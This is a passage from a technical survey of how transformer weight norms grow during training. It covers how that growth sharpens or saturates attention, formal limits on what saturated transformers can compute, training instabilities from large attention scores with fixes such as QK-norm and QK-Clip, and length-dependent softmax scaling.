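Thrampoulidis (2024) gives a partial answer in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*. Several tokens can follow the same context, but most never do. Suppose that in the training text "She is excellent at her role as a" is followed by "doctor" three times, by "lawyer" once and never by "run". The best prediction gives "doctor" 75%, "lawyer" 25% and "run" 0%. The first two probabilities need a logit difference of log 3, or about 1.1, which finite weights can provide. The zero would need an infinitely low logit for "run". If that logit is 5 below the one for "lawyer", "run" still gets 0.17%, and at 10 below it gets 0.001%.

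Thrampoulidis proved that gradient descent splits the weights into two parts. One part converges to finite values that reproduce the observed token proportions. The other grows forever, in the direction that separates the tokens that occur from those that don't by the widest margin. So the loss can push weights outwards even when the data contain uncertainty.

The theorem covers only the final matrix, which turns a context's vector into logits, and it keeps those vectors fixed. It also requires that the matrix be able to match the proportions for every context at once. A matrix acting on fixed vectors could hardly do this in a real model, whose vectors have thousands of entries while its training text has billions of contexts. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) instead lets each context have any vector, which is more freedom than a transformer has, since a transformer must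 compute all its vectors with shared weights. Even then, no finite logits reach the lowest possible loss, and the model can only approach it by making the logits ever larger.

A passage of several hundred words probably occurs only once in the training text, so only one token ever follows it. A large enough model could in principle memorise all these continuations, which would make the data separable. Repeated training on a small dataset can come close to memorising them all, but a single pass through a huge dataset does not.

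Measurements in language models give little sign that margin maximisation drives the growth. In Merrill and colleagues' small transformers, the steps became less aligned with the weights over time, whereas Ji and Telgarsky's theorem predicts more alignment for a network that has fitted its data. OPEN-1B's output matrix, where Thrampoulidis's result would apply most directly, grew at first and then shrank under weight decay. Some of its weights may still have moved in the direction he predicts, and splitting the matrix into his two parts would show whether they did.

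### Explanations without norms

Some theorists doubt that norms are the right way to describe what training prefers. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, give an example in which training fits the data by making every norm infinite. A network that multiplies several matrices together has to produce a 2 × 2 matrix from three known entries:

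| | |
|---|---|
| x | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

Any value of x fits, and the norm is smallest at x = 0. The determinant, which is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the off-diagonal entries, is −1 for every x. But gradient flow from a standard small starting point can't change the determinant's sign. If the determinant starts positive, it stays positive even as training brings the bottom-right entry close to 0 and the off-diagonal entries close to 1, which is possible only if x grows without limit.

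As x grows, the matrix gets closer to rank one, as one of its singular values becomes negligible. At x = 10, the two singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1. Training thus moves the matrix toward a lower rank while its norm keeps growing. The example uses squared loss and a starting point with a positive determinant, so it doesn't contradict the margin theorems, which concern classification. It does refute the general claim that gradient descent always leads to a small norm, and it suggests that gradient descent may lead to a low rank instead.

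A more radical view, the volume hypothesis, is that the optimiser hardly matters because most weight settings that fit the training data also generalise well. Researchers can test this in tiny networks with guess and check, which means drawing random weights until some fit the data. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether guess and check generalises as well as gradient descent. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where they could prove the answer.

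Reconstructing a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements is a larger version of the task in Razin and Cohen's example. As the layers of a network trained on this task get wider, guess and check becomes no better than choosing weights without looking at the data. This happens because a very wide random network produces a matrix with practically independent entries, so fitting the measured part gives no information about the rest. Gradient descent from a small starting point provably recovers the matrix in a two-layer linear network of any width, given suitable measurements. Good generalisation in wide networks of this kind must therefore come from the optimiser.

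Depth has the opposite effect to width. The product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one, so a deep network tends towards low rank before any training. When the correct matrix also has rank one, the chance that guess and check fails to generalise falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers. In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, guess and check got worse with width and better with depth, as predicted, while gradient descent did well throughout in linear and tanh networks.

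The depth result covers only linear networks whose random weights are rescaled so that their product has norm 1. These networks can generalise without norm growth, because the preference for low rank comes from the architecture. Neither result extends to transformers, where drawing random weights until a set fits the data is infeasible.

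## How growing weights sharpen attention

Larger weights change direction more slowly, and they can also change what a network computes. They do this in attention because softmax depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order. Attention scores of (2, 1, 0) give three positions 67%, 24% and 9% of the attention. Scores ten times as large, (20, 10, 0), give the first position 99.995%.

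Positions with exactly equal scores receive equal attention however much the scores are scaled up. Scores of (2, 2, 0) give 47%, 47% and 6%, while (20, 20, 0) gives the first two positions half each and the third about a billionth. When two scores are nearly equal, scaling eventually shifts almost all the attention to the higher one, but it takes a larger increase than when the scores are further apart. Scores of 2 and 1.9 split attention 52 to 48. The split becomes 73 to 27 when the scores are ten times as large, and the first position gets almost all the attention when they are a hundred times as large.

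Merrill and colleagues use the limit of this process to define the saturated network:

sf(x; θ) = lim f(x; cθ) as c → ∞

Here f(x; θ) is the original network's output for input x, and c multiplies all its parameters. A transformer layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. In the saturated network, each head puts all its attention on the highest-scoring position, or splits it equally if several positions tie for the highest score. The output vectors usually have no finite limit, because in an approximately homogeneous transformer they grow in proportion to c, but their direction can still converge.

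The weights don't need to grow much to have this effect. In the design that Merrill and colleagues' homogeneity proof covers, multiplying all parameters by c multiplies the attention scores by c⁴, so weights that are 78% larger make the scores ten times as large. If only the query and key matrices grow, the scores grow as c², and the matrices have to become 3.2 times as large. (QK-norm breaks this link.)

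### When does growth lead to saturation?

Merrill and colleagues proved that a network approaches a saturated network if all its parameters diverge at the same rate, up to a constant. Formally, the parameters at step t must approach c(t) · θ′, where θ′ is a fixed vector with no zero entries and c(t) is a number that grows without limit. The network's output for each input then approaches that of the saturated network with parameters θ′.

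This condition is much stronger than growth of the total norm, which happens even if one matrix grows and the rest don't change. In OPEN-1B, the value matrices kept growing after the query and key matrices had stopped, and growth in the value matrices doesn't sharpen attention. The norm of a random walk grows too, but its direction never settles, so the walk doesn't approach a fixed θ′.

Merrill and colleagues consider the condition reasonable for T5 because the norms of all its layers grew as √t. But a layer's norm can grow this way even if the proportions among its weights change. T5's norm grew about sevenfold between steps 10,000 and 524,288. If its query and key matrices had grown by that factor without changing direction, its attention scores would have become about 50 times as large.

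The proof also has a gap where scores tie. It replaces the trained parameters with exact multiples of θ′, on the grounds that the difference between them vanishes. Suppose a scalar query is c and two scalar keys are c + 1/c and c. As c grows, the difference between the keys shrinks to zero, but their scores are c² + 1 and c², which always differ by 1. Attention therefore stays split 73% to 27%, whereas the saturated network would split it evenly. Tarzanagh and colleagues' experiments suggest that trained attention can behave similarly, with a finite part of the weights setting the proportions among the chosen tokens.

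A language model trained on ordinary text can't saturate completely, because its output layer also has a softmax. In Thrampoulidis's example, where the right probabilities are 75% for "doctor" and 25% for "lawyer", a saturated model can only give one word 100% or each word 50%. Saturation is therefore a more plausible description of attention than of the whole model.

Sharp attention requires less than the proposition assumes. What matters at any point in training is the gap β between the highest score and the next one below it. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, give a bound for a head that attends over n positions. The differences between its softmax and saturated attention, added up over all positions, come to at most

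2n · e^(−β)

With 1,000 positions and a gap of 10, the bound is 0.09, compared with a largest possible difference of 2. With a gap of 5, the bound is 13, which is too large to be informative. Multiplying the query and key matrices by 1.41 each would double the gap from 5 to 10. This holds whether or not the direction of the weights ever settles.

On a computer, attention can saturate exactly even at a finite norm. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) points out that softmax becomes identical to saturated attention once exp(score − highest score) rounds to zero for every lower score. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, this requires every lower score to be at least about 104 below the highest.

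Weight decay undermines the proposition, since c(t) stops growing when the norm reaches equilibrium. The sharpness of attention then depends on the training settings. According to the noise formula for AdamW, doubling the weight decay shrinks the typical weight by 29%, which halves the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. If nothing else compensated, a gap of 4 between the attention scores of two positions would shrink to 2, and the split of attention between them would change from 98%/2% to 88%/12%. The learned multipliers in front of the attention layer could restore the gap, so the formula alone can't predict how sharp a model's attention will be.

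### Scaling trained networks by 1,000

To measure saturation, Merrill and colleagues multiplied all the parameters of a trained network by 1,000 and compared each layer's vectors before and after the change. They measured cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' lengths, and averaged it over 100 sentences from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English. They tested the base versions of the language models T5, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet.

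| Model | Similarity to the scaled copy |
|---|---|
| T5 and XLNet | at least 0.9 in the final layer |
| RoBERTa | 0.94 in the second-to-last layer, 0.65 in the final layer |
| BERT | lower than the others |
| Small models trained by the team | 1.00 |
| Randomly initialised networks | about 0, except for T5 |

Every pretrained model was more similar to its scaled copy than a randomly initialised network of the same design was to its own. RoBERTa had a higher similarity than BERT, and Merrill and colleagues suggest this is because it was trained for longer, since the two are built much alike. They don't know why their own small models saturated more fully than the large ones, but suspect that size plays a part.

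Pretraining changes much more about a network than its norm, so this comparison doesn't show that norm growth caused the saturation. In a more direct test, they multiplied the parameters of randomly initialised transformers by larger and larger numbers, and each network's similarity to its saturated version quickly approached 1. Scale alone can therefore saturate a network. The reverse experiment would be to shrink a trained model's parameters to their initial norm without changing their direction, and see how much of the similarity disappears.

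A cosine similarity of 0.9 also leaves room for sizeable differences, since it corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees. RoBERTa's 0.65 corresponds to 49 degrees. A few large entries can also dominate the cosine. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.99 even though their smaller entries, which may be the ones that matter for the next prediction, are completely different. Vectors in trained transformers often have a few extremely large entries. Residual connections can hide differences too, because they carry a layer's input forward whatever its attention does.

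The small models' 1.00 is harder to dismiss, but the test still compares only internal vectors. A more informative test would multiply only the query and key matrices, leave the output layer unchanged, and measure how much the loss rises.

### Heads that select and heads that average

If a single position has the highest score, a saturated attention head retrieves that position's information, which Merrill and colleagues call an argmax operation. If all positions tie, the head averages their information.

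Averaging lets a network count. Suppose a head averages over the string 1101, reading each symbol as a number. The result is 0.75, the proportion of ones, and a later layer can compare it with 0.5 to tell whether most symbols are ones. By comparing several such proportions, a network can check that a string has equal numbers of a's, b's and c's. A head that retrieves only one position can't compute these proportions.

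Merrill and colleagues looked for both kinds of head in the models they trained on newspaper text. They multiplied the parameters by a large constant, then counted how many positions each head attended to. Most heads attended to either about one position or about 41. The inputs were 83 tokens long and each position could see only itself and earlier ones, so 41 is roughly the average number of positions available. In the better of the two designs, a few heads fell in between, and the team left the question of what those heads do to later work.

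Multiplying the parameters by a large constant turns a small difference between two attention scores into a large one, so attention should collapse onto a single position unless the scores are exactly equal. It is therefore surprising that some heads still averaged over positions after the scaling. The keys of these heads may have been identical at every position. Such a head would average at any scale, but perhaps because it had never learned to tell positions apart.

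The simplest averaging head doesn't fit the proposition either, because the formal condition requires every weight to grow. This head's query and key weights are zero, which makes every score zero. More generally, a head can average approximately by keeping its query and key weights small. So norm growth helps explain heads that select one position, but not heads that average.

### How sharp is attention in current models?

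Several later studies measure how concentrated attention is, usually by its entropy, which is 0 when one position gets all the attention and log n when n positions share it equally. In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, language models from Meta and Alibaba. Some heads were almost completely saturated, with entropy below 0.00001 throughout a text, while the entropy of others varied a good deal from passage to passage.

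These figures probably overstate how sharp the attention is. To save computation, Xu and colleagues divided the text into segments and represented each one by the largest and smallest values of every entry in its queries and keys. They then multiplied these vectors together without dividing by the square root of the number of entries in a key. Keys in both models have 128 entries, so leaving out this step alone makes the scores about 11 times as large.

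Their other finding is less affected by this. The same head could have near-zero entropy on one text and much higher entropy on another. The parameters were the same for both texts, and so was their norm, so the norm can't determine by itself how sharp a head is. The text also affects the gaps between scores.

A head can also attend to one position without retrieving anything useful from it. Language models often direct a large share of attention to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern known as an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes sinks as storing extra attention without contributing to the values, the information a head collects from each position. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, give examples from Llama-3.1-8B in which the first token receives much of the attention but contributes very little to the output.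 Some of the apparent sharpness may therefore come from the sink, and attention to the rest of the text could be more diffuse.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also found that the sink's value vectors were small and pointed slightly away from those of other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2. When they shrank these vectors towards zero, the model's predictions got steadily worse, so the sink does more than absorb attention. They suggest that it cancels the combined effect of many small shares of attention spread over other tokens. In a fully saturated head those shares would be zero, so there would be nothing to cancel.

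Architecture may also affect which heads are sharp. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) maps the average entropy of every head in two Qwen3 models with the same number of layers and heads but different widths. The two maps look very similar, while a Llama model's map looks different. Models in one family also tend to share training data and methods, which may partly explain the similarity.

These results suggest that some attention heads are sharply focused and others are more diffuse. None of the studies multiplies a current model's parameters and compares the outputs, so they don't directly update the 2020 measurements.

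### What sharp attention can compute

If training does push attention towards saturation, the limits of saturated networks could help us understand what transformers learn. Theorists study these limits with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. A network recognises a language if it accepts exactly the strings in the set, however long they are.

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) studied strictly hard attention, in which each head attends to exactly one position and a tie goes to the earliest. He proved that such a transformer can't recognise PARITY, the set of strings with an even number of ones, or correctly nested brackets of arbitrary depth.

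His proof fixes a small share of the input symbols so that the heads in the first layer attend to them, then repeats this for each later layer. The network's output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. Flipping any one of the ignored symbols changes whether the number of ones is even, but not the network's answer.

The argument applies only to languages sensitive enough that fixing a small share of a string's symbols leaves its membership undecided. Strings made entirely of ones are easy to recognise, because a head can attend to any zero, and one zero is enough to reject the string. Nested brackets can also be recognised if their depth is bounded. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) proves that D + 1 layers of hard attention are enough for a maximum depth of D.

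Saturated attention is more powerful than strictly hard attention because it can average over ties. In *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021) compare both with logic circuits whose number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. Earlier work had shown that such circuits can do anything strictly hard attention can, using only AND and OR gates. These circuits can't decide whether a string contains more ones than zeros, but one saturated head can do so by averaging. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith proved that the circuits can imitate any saturated transformer if they also have threshold gates, which check whether at least k of their inputs are 1.

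This limit depends on how the network stores numbers. With exact fractions, a saturated transformer could recognise any language. It could represent a one at position i by 1 divided by the i-th prime, and a zero by 0. The string 101 would then give 1/2 + 1/5 = 7/10. The prime factors of 10 are 2 and 5, the first and third primes, so the ones are at positions 1 and 3. A head can pack the whole string into one number this way, and a sufficiently powerful later layer could decode it. Real computers use floating-point numbers, whose denominators are powers of 2, so this encoding doesn't work, and each vector can hold only an amount of information proportional to the logarithm of the string's length.

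The proof doesn't cover softmax, whose exponentials can take too many digits to store exactly. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) replaced the saturation assumption with the assumption that the network's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and reached essentially the same limit. The threshold-circuit limit can therefore apply to a transformer whether its weights are large or small.

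Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, proved that softmax and saturated attention recognise exactly the same languages when numbers have a fixed number of digits. The proof covers transformers in which each position attends only to earlier ones and has no information about its place in the string. These networks can check the order of earlier symbols, such as whether an a came before a b and that b came before a c. They can't recognise PARITY, or even brackets nested to a fixed depth.

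*Unique Hard Attention* (2025) adds that strictly hard attention has the same power in this setting if ties go to the earliest position. It becomes more powerful if ties go to the latest position, because it can then find the most recent occurrence of something. That may be why transformers struggle with a task that requires recalling the last symbol written to memory.

Merrill and colleagues suggested that norm growth restricts a transformer to a less powerful kind of network, and that this restriction is part of its inductive bias. The later theorems weaken that argument, since a transformer with fixed precision has the same limits before and after saturation. Saturation could still make some solutions within those limits easier to reach, but theorems about which languages a transformer can recognise don't address this.

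### What networks can express and what they learn

A theorem that a transformer can recognise a language guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Gradient descent may not find them, or may find others that work only on strings like those in the training data.

Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith trained one-layer transformers on the majority task, using strings with an average length of 50, and tested them on strings with average lengths of up to 250. The networks learned the task, and those without position information generalised best. Networks with the original transformer's standard position signals generalised worst, although they can also express the averaging solution.

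Li and Cotterell tested how well their theory predicts what networks learn. They trained transformers on 12 languages using strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. For each language, they used five random seeds and three learning rates. The table shows some of the results.

| Language | Possible in theory? | Best run | Average run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified by the first symbol | yes | 100% | 99.4% |
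| LT-1, another language within the limits | yes | 100% | 88.8% |
| Identified by the last symbol | no | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Brackets nested one deep | no | 87.7% | 71.5% |
| PARITY | no | 52.1% | 50.6% |

Each of the five languages that the theory allows had at least one perfect run, and none of the other seven did. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time, had a perfect run on each of the 12, so the training data contained enough information to learn every rule.

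But numerical precision can't explain the failures directly. The networks used 32-bit numbers, which are precise enough for a head to average over every position in even the longest test strings. The one-layer networks that learned majority show that transformers can learn to count at these lengths, even though majority also lies outside the theoretical limits for fixed precision. Those limits only rule out handling strings of every length, so a network can still succeed on strings of a few hundred symbols. The close match between theory and experiment must also reflect which solutions training tends to find. Li and Cotterell didn't vary the norm or measure saturation, so their results don't show whether growing weights contributed.

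Brösamle and Eckstein proved that a softmax transformer can imitate any computer program for a limited number of steps, if it can write out intermediate steps and its depth and width grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. Their construction starts from a saturated network whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, then multiplies the query and key matrices by a factor large enough for softmax to closely approximate saturated attention. This factor grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of steps, so sharp attention doesn't require enormous weights.

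They then trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out a search. With six layers, a model trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens did poorly on the longer ones. Adding two layers fixed this, as their theory suggested it might, while raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. But they caution that their theory overestimates what transformers learn on simpler tasks, such as following the rules of a small automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as it reads a string. Transformers can express these tasks but are hard to train on them.

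## How sharp attention can and must be

As the query and key matrices grow, attention scores move further apart. A head needs widely separated scores to pick out one relevant position in a long text, but very large scores can make training fail.

### When scores get too large

Training can hardly change where a saturated head attends, even if it attends to the wrong position, because its attention barely responds to changes in the scores. A position's share of the attention, a, changes with its own score at the rate a(1 − a). With two positions, this rate is 0.105 when their scores differ by 2 and 0.000045 when they differ by 10.

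Teams training very large transformers, including an image model with 22 billion parameters, had reported runs that failed as attention scores grew. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues reproduced the failure in much smaller language models by raising the learning rate (*Small-scale Proxies for Large-scale Transformer Training Instabilities*, 2024). Every run whose largest attention score passed 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to the smaller models and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained that model, and it diverged.

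Wortsman and colleagues link this to the norm growth that Merrill and colleagues described. Of the quantities they tested, only attention scores grow with the square of the typical weight, so these scores become large first. Their measurements also suggest that the queries and keys had become longer, not better aligned.

The learning rate matters so much because it largely determines the size of the weights. In these runs, weight decay removed the same fraction of each weight per step regardless of the learning rate η. The noise calculation then gives a typical weight size proportional to η, rather than to √η as with PyTorch's AdamW. Without QK-norm, raising the learning rate tenfold should therefore make the scores about 100 times as large.

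Saturated softmax probably doesn't fully explain the instability. The instability also appeared when Wortsman and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that treats each score separately, so that positions don't compete for attention.

*QUEST* (2026) explains that long queries and long keys have different effects. An attention score is the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between them. A longer query scales up all its scores, which sharpens its attention. A longer key draws more attention to its position from every query that points in roughly the same direction. Positions with short keys then receive less attention and contribute less to the updates. This can in turn lengthen the queries, until attention collapses onto a few positions.

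### Holding the scores down

QK-norm can keep attention scores within a fixed range. Suppose a head's queries and keys have 128 entries and RMSNorm gives each a length of √128. The dot product of a query and a key then lies between −128 and 128, and the usual division by √128 puts the score between −11.3 and 11.3, however large the query and key weight matrices become. Wortsman and colleagues could train models with QK-norm at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, and a model with 1.2 billion parameters still reached a low loss at 0.3.

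Many versions of QK-norm multiply the normalised vectors by learned gains, which removes the limit on attention scores. If the gains for queries and keys both reach 3, scores can be nine times as large. Donaghy and colleagues describe the product of the two gains as an unbounded attention temperature (temperature controls how sharp or flat the softmax is). In an early attempt at OPEN-1B, this product drove attention towards collapse.

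The gains grew because faulty low-precision code had cut off the gradient to the queries, and the team fixed the code and removed the gains at the same time, so this case doesn't show that learned gains are unsafe in general. OLMo 2 and Qwen3 both kept their learned gains. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026), which also deals with collapse in low-precision training, describes a safeguard that monitors the weights, switches on QK-norm without gains when the weights cross a threshold, and leaves it on for the rest of the run.

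QK-norm doesn't suit every design. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a language model with about a trillion parameters, explains that the model's attention never constructs its full keys when generating text, so it can't normalise them. Another option is a soft cap, which smoothly limits the size of attention scores, but the products of queries and keys can keep growing before the cap is applied.

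The Kimi team instead shrank the weights themselves, with a method called QK-Clip. After each training step, it checks the largest score that each head produced in the batch. If that score exceeds 100, the method multiplies the head's query and key weights by the square root of 100 divided by the score. A head with a largest score of 400 thus has both matrices halved, which brings the score down to 100. (Heads share one part of the key, so the method leaves that part alone and shrinks the matching part of the query by the full ratio.)

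The team needed such a limit because they trained with Muon. When they trained a 53-billion-parameter model without clipping, the largest score soon passed 1,000. They trained Kimi K2 with QK-Clip on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the loss never jumped suddenly. QK-Clip acted on 12.7% of the heads at least once in the first 70,000 steps and then became inactive, because every head's scores had fallen below 100. Weight decay may explain the fall, though the report doesn't test this. The evidence that clipping does no harm comes from a 3-billion-parameter model, whose loss hardly changed with a threshold of only 30.

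The Frobenius norm is an imperfect guide to this danger. The largest singular values of the query and key matrices limit how large a score can get, because they determine how far each matrix can stretch a vector. A matrix with singular values 2, 0, 0 and 0 has the same Frobenius norm as one with 1, 1, 1 and 1, but it can stretch a vector twice as far.

The Kimi team suspect that Muon enlarges the largest singular values because each update pushes equally in many directions, some of which probably match directions that the matrix already stretches. But they scaled Muon's updates to the typical size of Adam's, and an update of a given Frobenius norm has a smaller largest singular value when it is spread evenly. A single Muon step can therefore add less to the largest singular value than a concentrated step could, so Muon's updates would have to push in the same directions over many steps to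 make up for this.

Large attention scores can be harmless. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that about 27 heads would exceed Kimi's clipping threshold of 100 when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These heads serve as attention sinks, and their large scores come from biases in the queries and keys. Fine-tuning changed the norms of the query and key weights by less than 0.05%, and the largest score stayed within 1% of its original value. Clipping would therefore have interfered with working heads when there was no growth to prevent.

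### When scores get too small

Suppose one position's score exceeds all the others by a gap g, and the other n − 1 positions tie. Its share of the attention is

1 / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−g))

If one position's attention score is 5 higher than every other position's, it gets 60% of the attention among 100 positions but only 1.5% among 10,000. To keep 60%, the gap must rise to 9.6 among 10,000 positions and 14.2 among a million. The gap needed grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. If scores scale with the product of the query and key matrices, both matrices would have to be 39% larger to raise the gap from 5 to 9.6.

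Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this dilution is unavoidable for a trained transformer with a fixed vocabulary. If a head's highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no position among n can receive more than e^δ / n of the attention. δ has a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the text, because the tokens come from a finite list and each layer only averages their vectors and transforms them continuously, which keeps the vectors within a bounded region. Every position's share of attention therefore falls towards zero as the text gets longer.

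They also proved that δ is at most twice the product of four quantities: the largest singular values of the query and key matrices, and the lengths of the longest vectors that enter them. If normalisation fixes those lengths, only larger weights can make attention sharper. Norm growth is therefore useful up to a point, because a head whose query and key weights stayed very small could not focus on one position.

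In practice δ is often modest. When Veličković and colleagues ran Gemma 2B, a language model from Google, on a file of about 4,000 tokens of code, δ averaged 5.7 across its heads and reached 14.8 at most. A token gets the most attention when it has the highest score and all others tie for the lowest. In that case, a δ of 5.7 gives it about 7% of the attention, and a δ of 14.8 gives it more than 99%. A head with the average δ therefore couldn't have concentrated on a single token in that file, though some heads could.

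In a small experiment that shows how attention loses sharpness, researchers trained a network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16, then tested it on larger sets. They also tried an adaptive temperature, which sharpens softmax when attention is spread out and requires no retraining.

| Items in the set | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
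| 128 | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

Sharpening helped only a little, probably because dilution is not the only problem. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the largest two differ by about 0.06 on average in a set of 16, but by only 0.00006 in a set of 16,384. A network that was accurate enough for small sets will therefore often give the highest score to the wrong item in a large one. Putting all the attention on the highest score makes these errors worse, and Veličković and colleagues warn that larger weights make them more likely. Gemma 2B did better on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks when they fine-tuned it with the adaptive temperature.

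### Scaling scores with the length of the text

A trained model uses the same weights for texts of every length, so norm growth can't make the gap between attention scores widen as the text gets longer. Engineers can instead change the attention formula to widen the gap. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) proposes multiplying the scores by s · log n, where n is the number of positions and s is a learned number. Models trained this way did better on texts longer than those in training, and switching existing models to the new formula also helped somewhat.

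*Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) separately tested the same change and found that it improved performance on longer texts with almost every positional encoding tried, but wasn't enough without a good one. *TabICLv2* (2026) reviews these remedies and describes another approach, which computes a separate temperature for each query so that sharpness depends on content rather than length.

Scaling that is too strong also does damage. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified attention layer in which every token has a score of γ log n with itself and ργ log n with every other token, where γ sets the strength of the scaling and ρ is the cosine similarity between any two tokens. The layer's behaviour changes abruptly at γ = 1/(1 − ρ).

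For ρ = 0.5 this critical value is 2. With 10,000 tokens, about half of each token's attention then falls on itself. At γ = 1 only 1% does, and the rest is spread almost evenly, so all tokens end up with nearly the same vector. At γ = 3 the share is 99%, and each token receives almost no information from the others. Residual connections partly prevent the vectors from becoming the same at low γ, because they carry each token's own vector forward.

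The logarithm depends on assumptions about how similar the tokens are, so no single rule is right for every head. Chen and colleagues obtain a critical scaling of √(log n) if the scores are independent random numbers with a bell-shaped distribution. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) instead assumes that tokens point in random directions in d dimensions. Longer texts then contain more tokens that closely resemble the query's target, and the critical scaling is n^(2/(d−1)). In three dimensions, this is proportional to n. In 128 dimensions, it grows by only 16% when a text goes from 100 to a million tokens, while log n triples.

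By the same arithmetic, QK-norm limits how sharp attention can be. If queries and keys have 128 entries and no gains, a key that matches the query perfectly scores 11.3, and keys at right angles to the query score 0. If all the other keys are at right angles, the matching position gets half of the attention in a text of about 82,000 positions, and less in longer texts. This limit hardly matters for OPEN-1B, which trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. A model for texts of a million tokens might need gains, or scores that scale with length.

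### When every symbol matters

Some tasks need something other than sharp attention. Parity depends on every symbol in a string, so concentrating on one position doesn't help. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, measure how much a function depends on individual symbols by its average sensitivity. For a function with two possible outputs, this is the number of symbols in a string that would change the output if flipped, averaged over all strings of length n. They compare four functions:

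| Function | Output | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | whether the number of ones is even | n |
| Majority | whether most symbols are ones | proportional to √n |
| First | the first symbol | 1 |
| Mean | the average of the symbols | 1/n |

When attention is spread over n positions, flipping one symbol changes the result only in proportion to 1/n. A network that computes parity must turn this change into the opposite answer. Layer normalisation can do so because it divides by the standard deviation. It turns (0.501, 0.499) into (1, −1) and (0.499, 0.501) into (−1, 1), enlarging the difference 1,000 times.

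Hahn and Rofin proved that a sensitive function requires either large weights or strong amplification of this kind:

C · average of B² ≥ s / √(n log n) − H/n

Here s is the average sensitivity, H is the number of heads per layer, and B is the product over all layers of the amplification by layer normalisation. C depends on the weights and grows exponentially with the query and key matrices from the second layer onwards. For parity, the first term on the right is about 4.7 at length 100 and 33 at length 10,000, so if the weights stay fixed, amplification must increase with length. For the other three functions, the right-hand side doesn't grow.

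The bound is of little use for strings of practical length, because C can be enormous. In a two-layer network with 64 entries per vector, C is about 10^111 when the second layer's query–key product has a largest singular value of 1. Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that their results concern the limit of very long strings.

Their second theorem is that, for a wide enough transformer that computes parity, any random change to the weights, however small, ruins the output on average once the strings are long enough. The mean squared change in the output approaches at least about 1, the same as if every correct answer of 1 or −1 were replaced by 0. In the example above, a weight change that adds 0.01 to the first entry gives (0.511, 0.499) and (0.509, 0.501). Layer normalisation turns both into (1, −1), so the difference that encoded the answer is lost.

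Such a solution sits in a sharp minimum of the loss, which training has trouble finding and easily moves out of. Larger weights only make the problem appear at longer input lengths. Scaling the attention scores by log n in the first layer doesn't remove it either, though it helps with functions like *first*, which need attention on a single position.

Hahn and Rofin tested these predictions by training transformers on each function with strings of length 4 to 30, ten times per length. For parity, the minima became steadily sharper as the strings got longer. For majority, first and mean, the minima were orders of magnitude less sharp and changed little with length. They discarded runs that failed to learn the function, so the comparison covers only successful solutions.

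Further experiments varied the learning rate and weight decay. For all four functions, networks with smaller parameter norms had more amplification. Longer strings required larger parameter norms or more amplification for parity, but had no visible effect for the other three functions. Because the proved bound is so loose, these measurements are better evidence than the theorem for the trade-off in small networks.

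Weight decay moves a network along this trade-off. In training runs on parity with 25-symbol strings, the loss dropped suddenly while sharpness rose and amplification jumped slightly. Weight decay then reduced the parameter norm, and amplification grew exponentially. The networks still computed parity, so the falling norm did not mean they had moved to a simpler function. Norm growth should have the opposite effect, making sensitive functions easier to represent at a given length. This complicates Merrill and colleagues' suggestion that growth restricts what a transformer computes.

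Transformers also tend to learn insensitive functions when the training data fit more than one function. Hahn and Rofin trained networks on part of the 1,024 strings of length 10, labelled by random functions. When the networks labelled the remaining strings, the resulting function was less sensitive than the original. New networks trained on the first networks' answers for all 1,024 strings had flatter minima than networks trained on the original labels. This tendency helps only if the correct function is insensitive.

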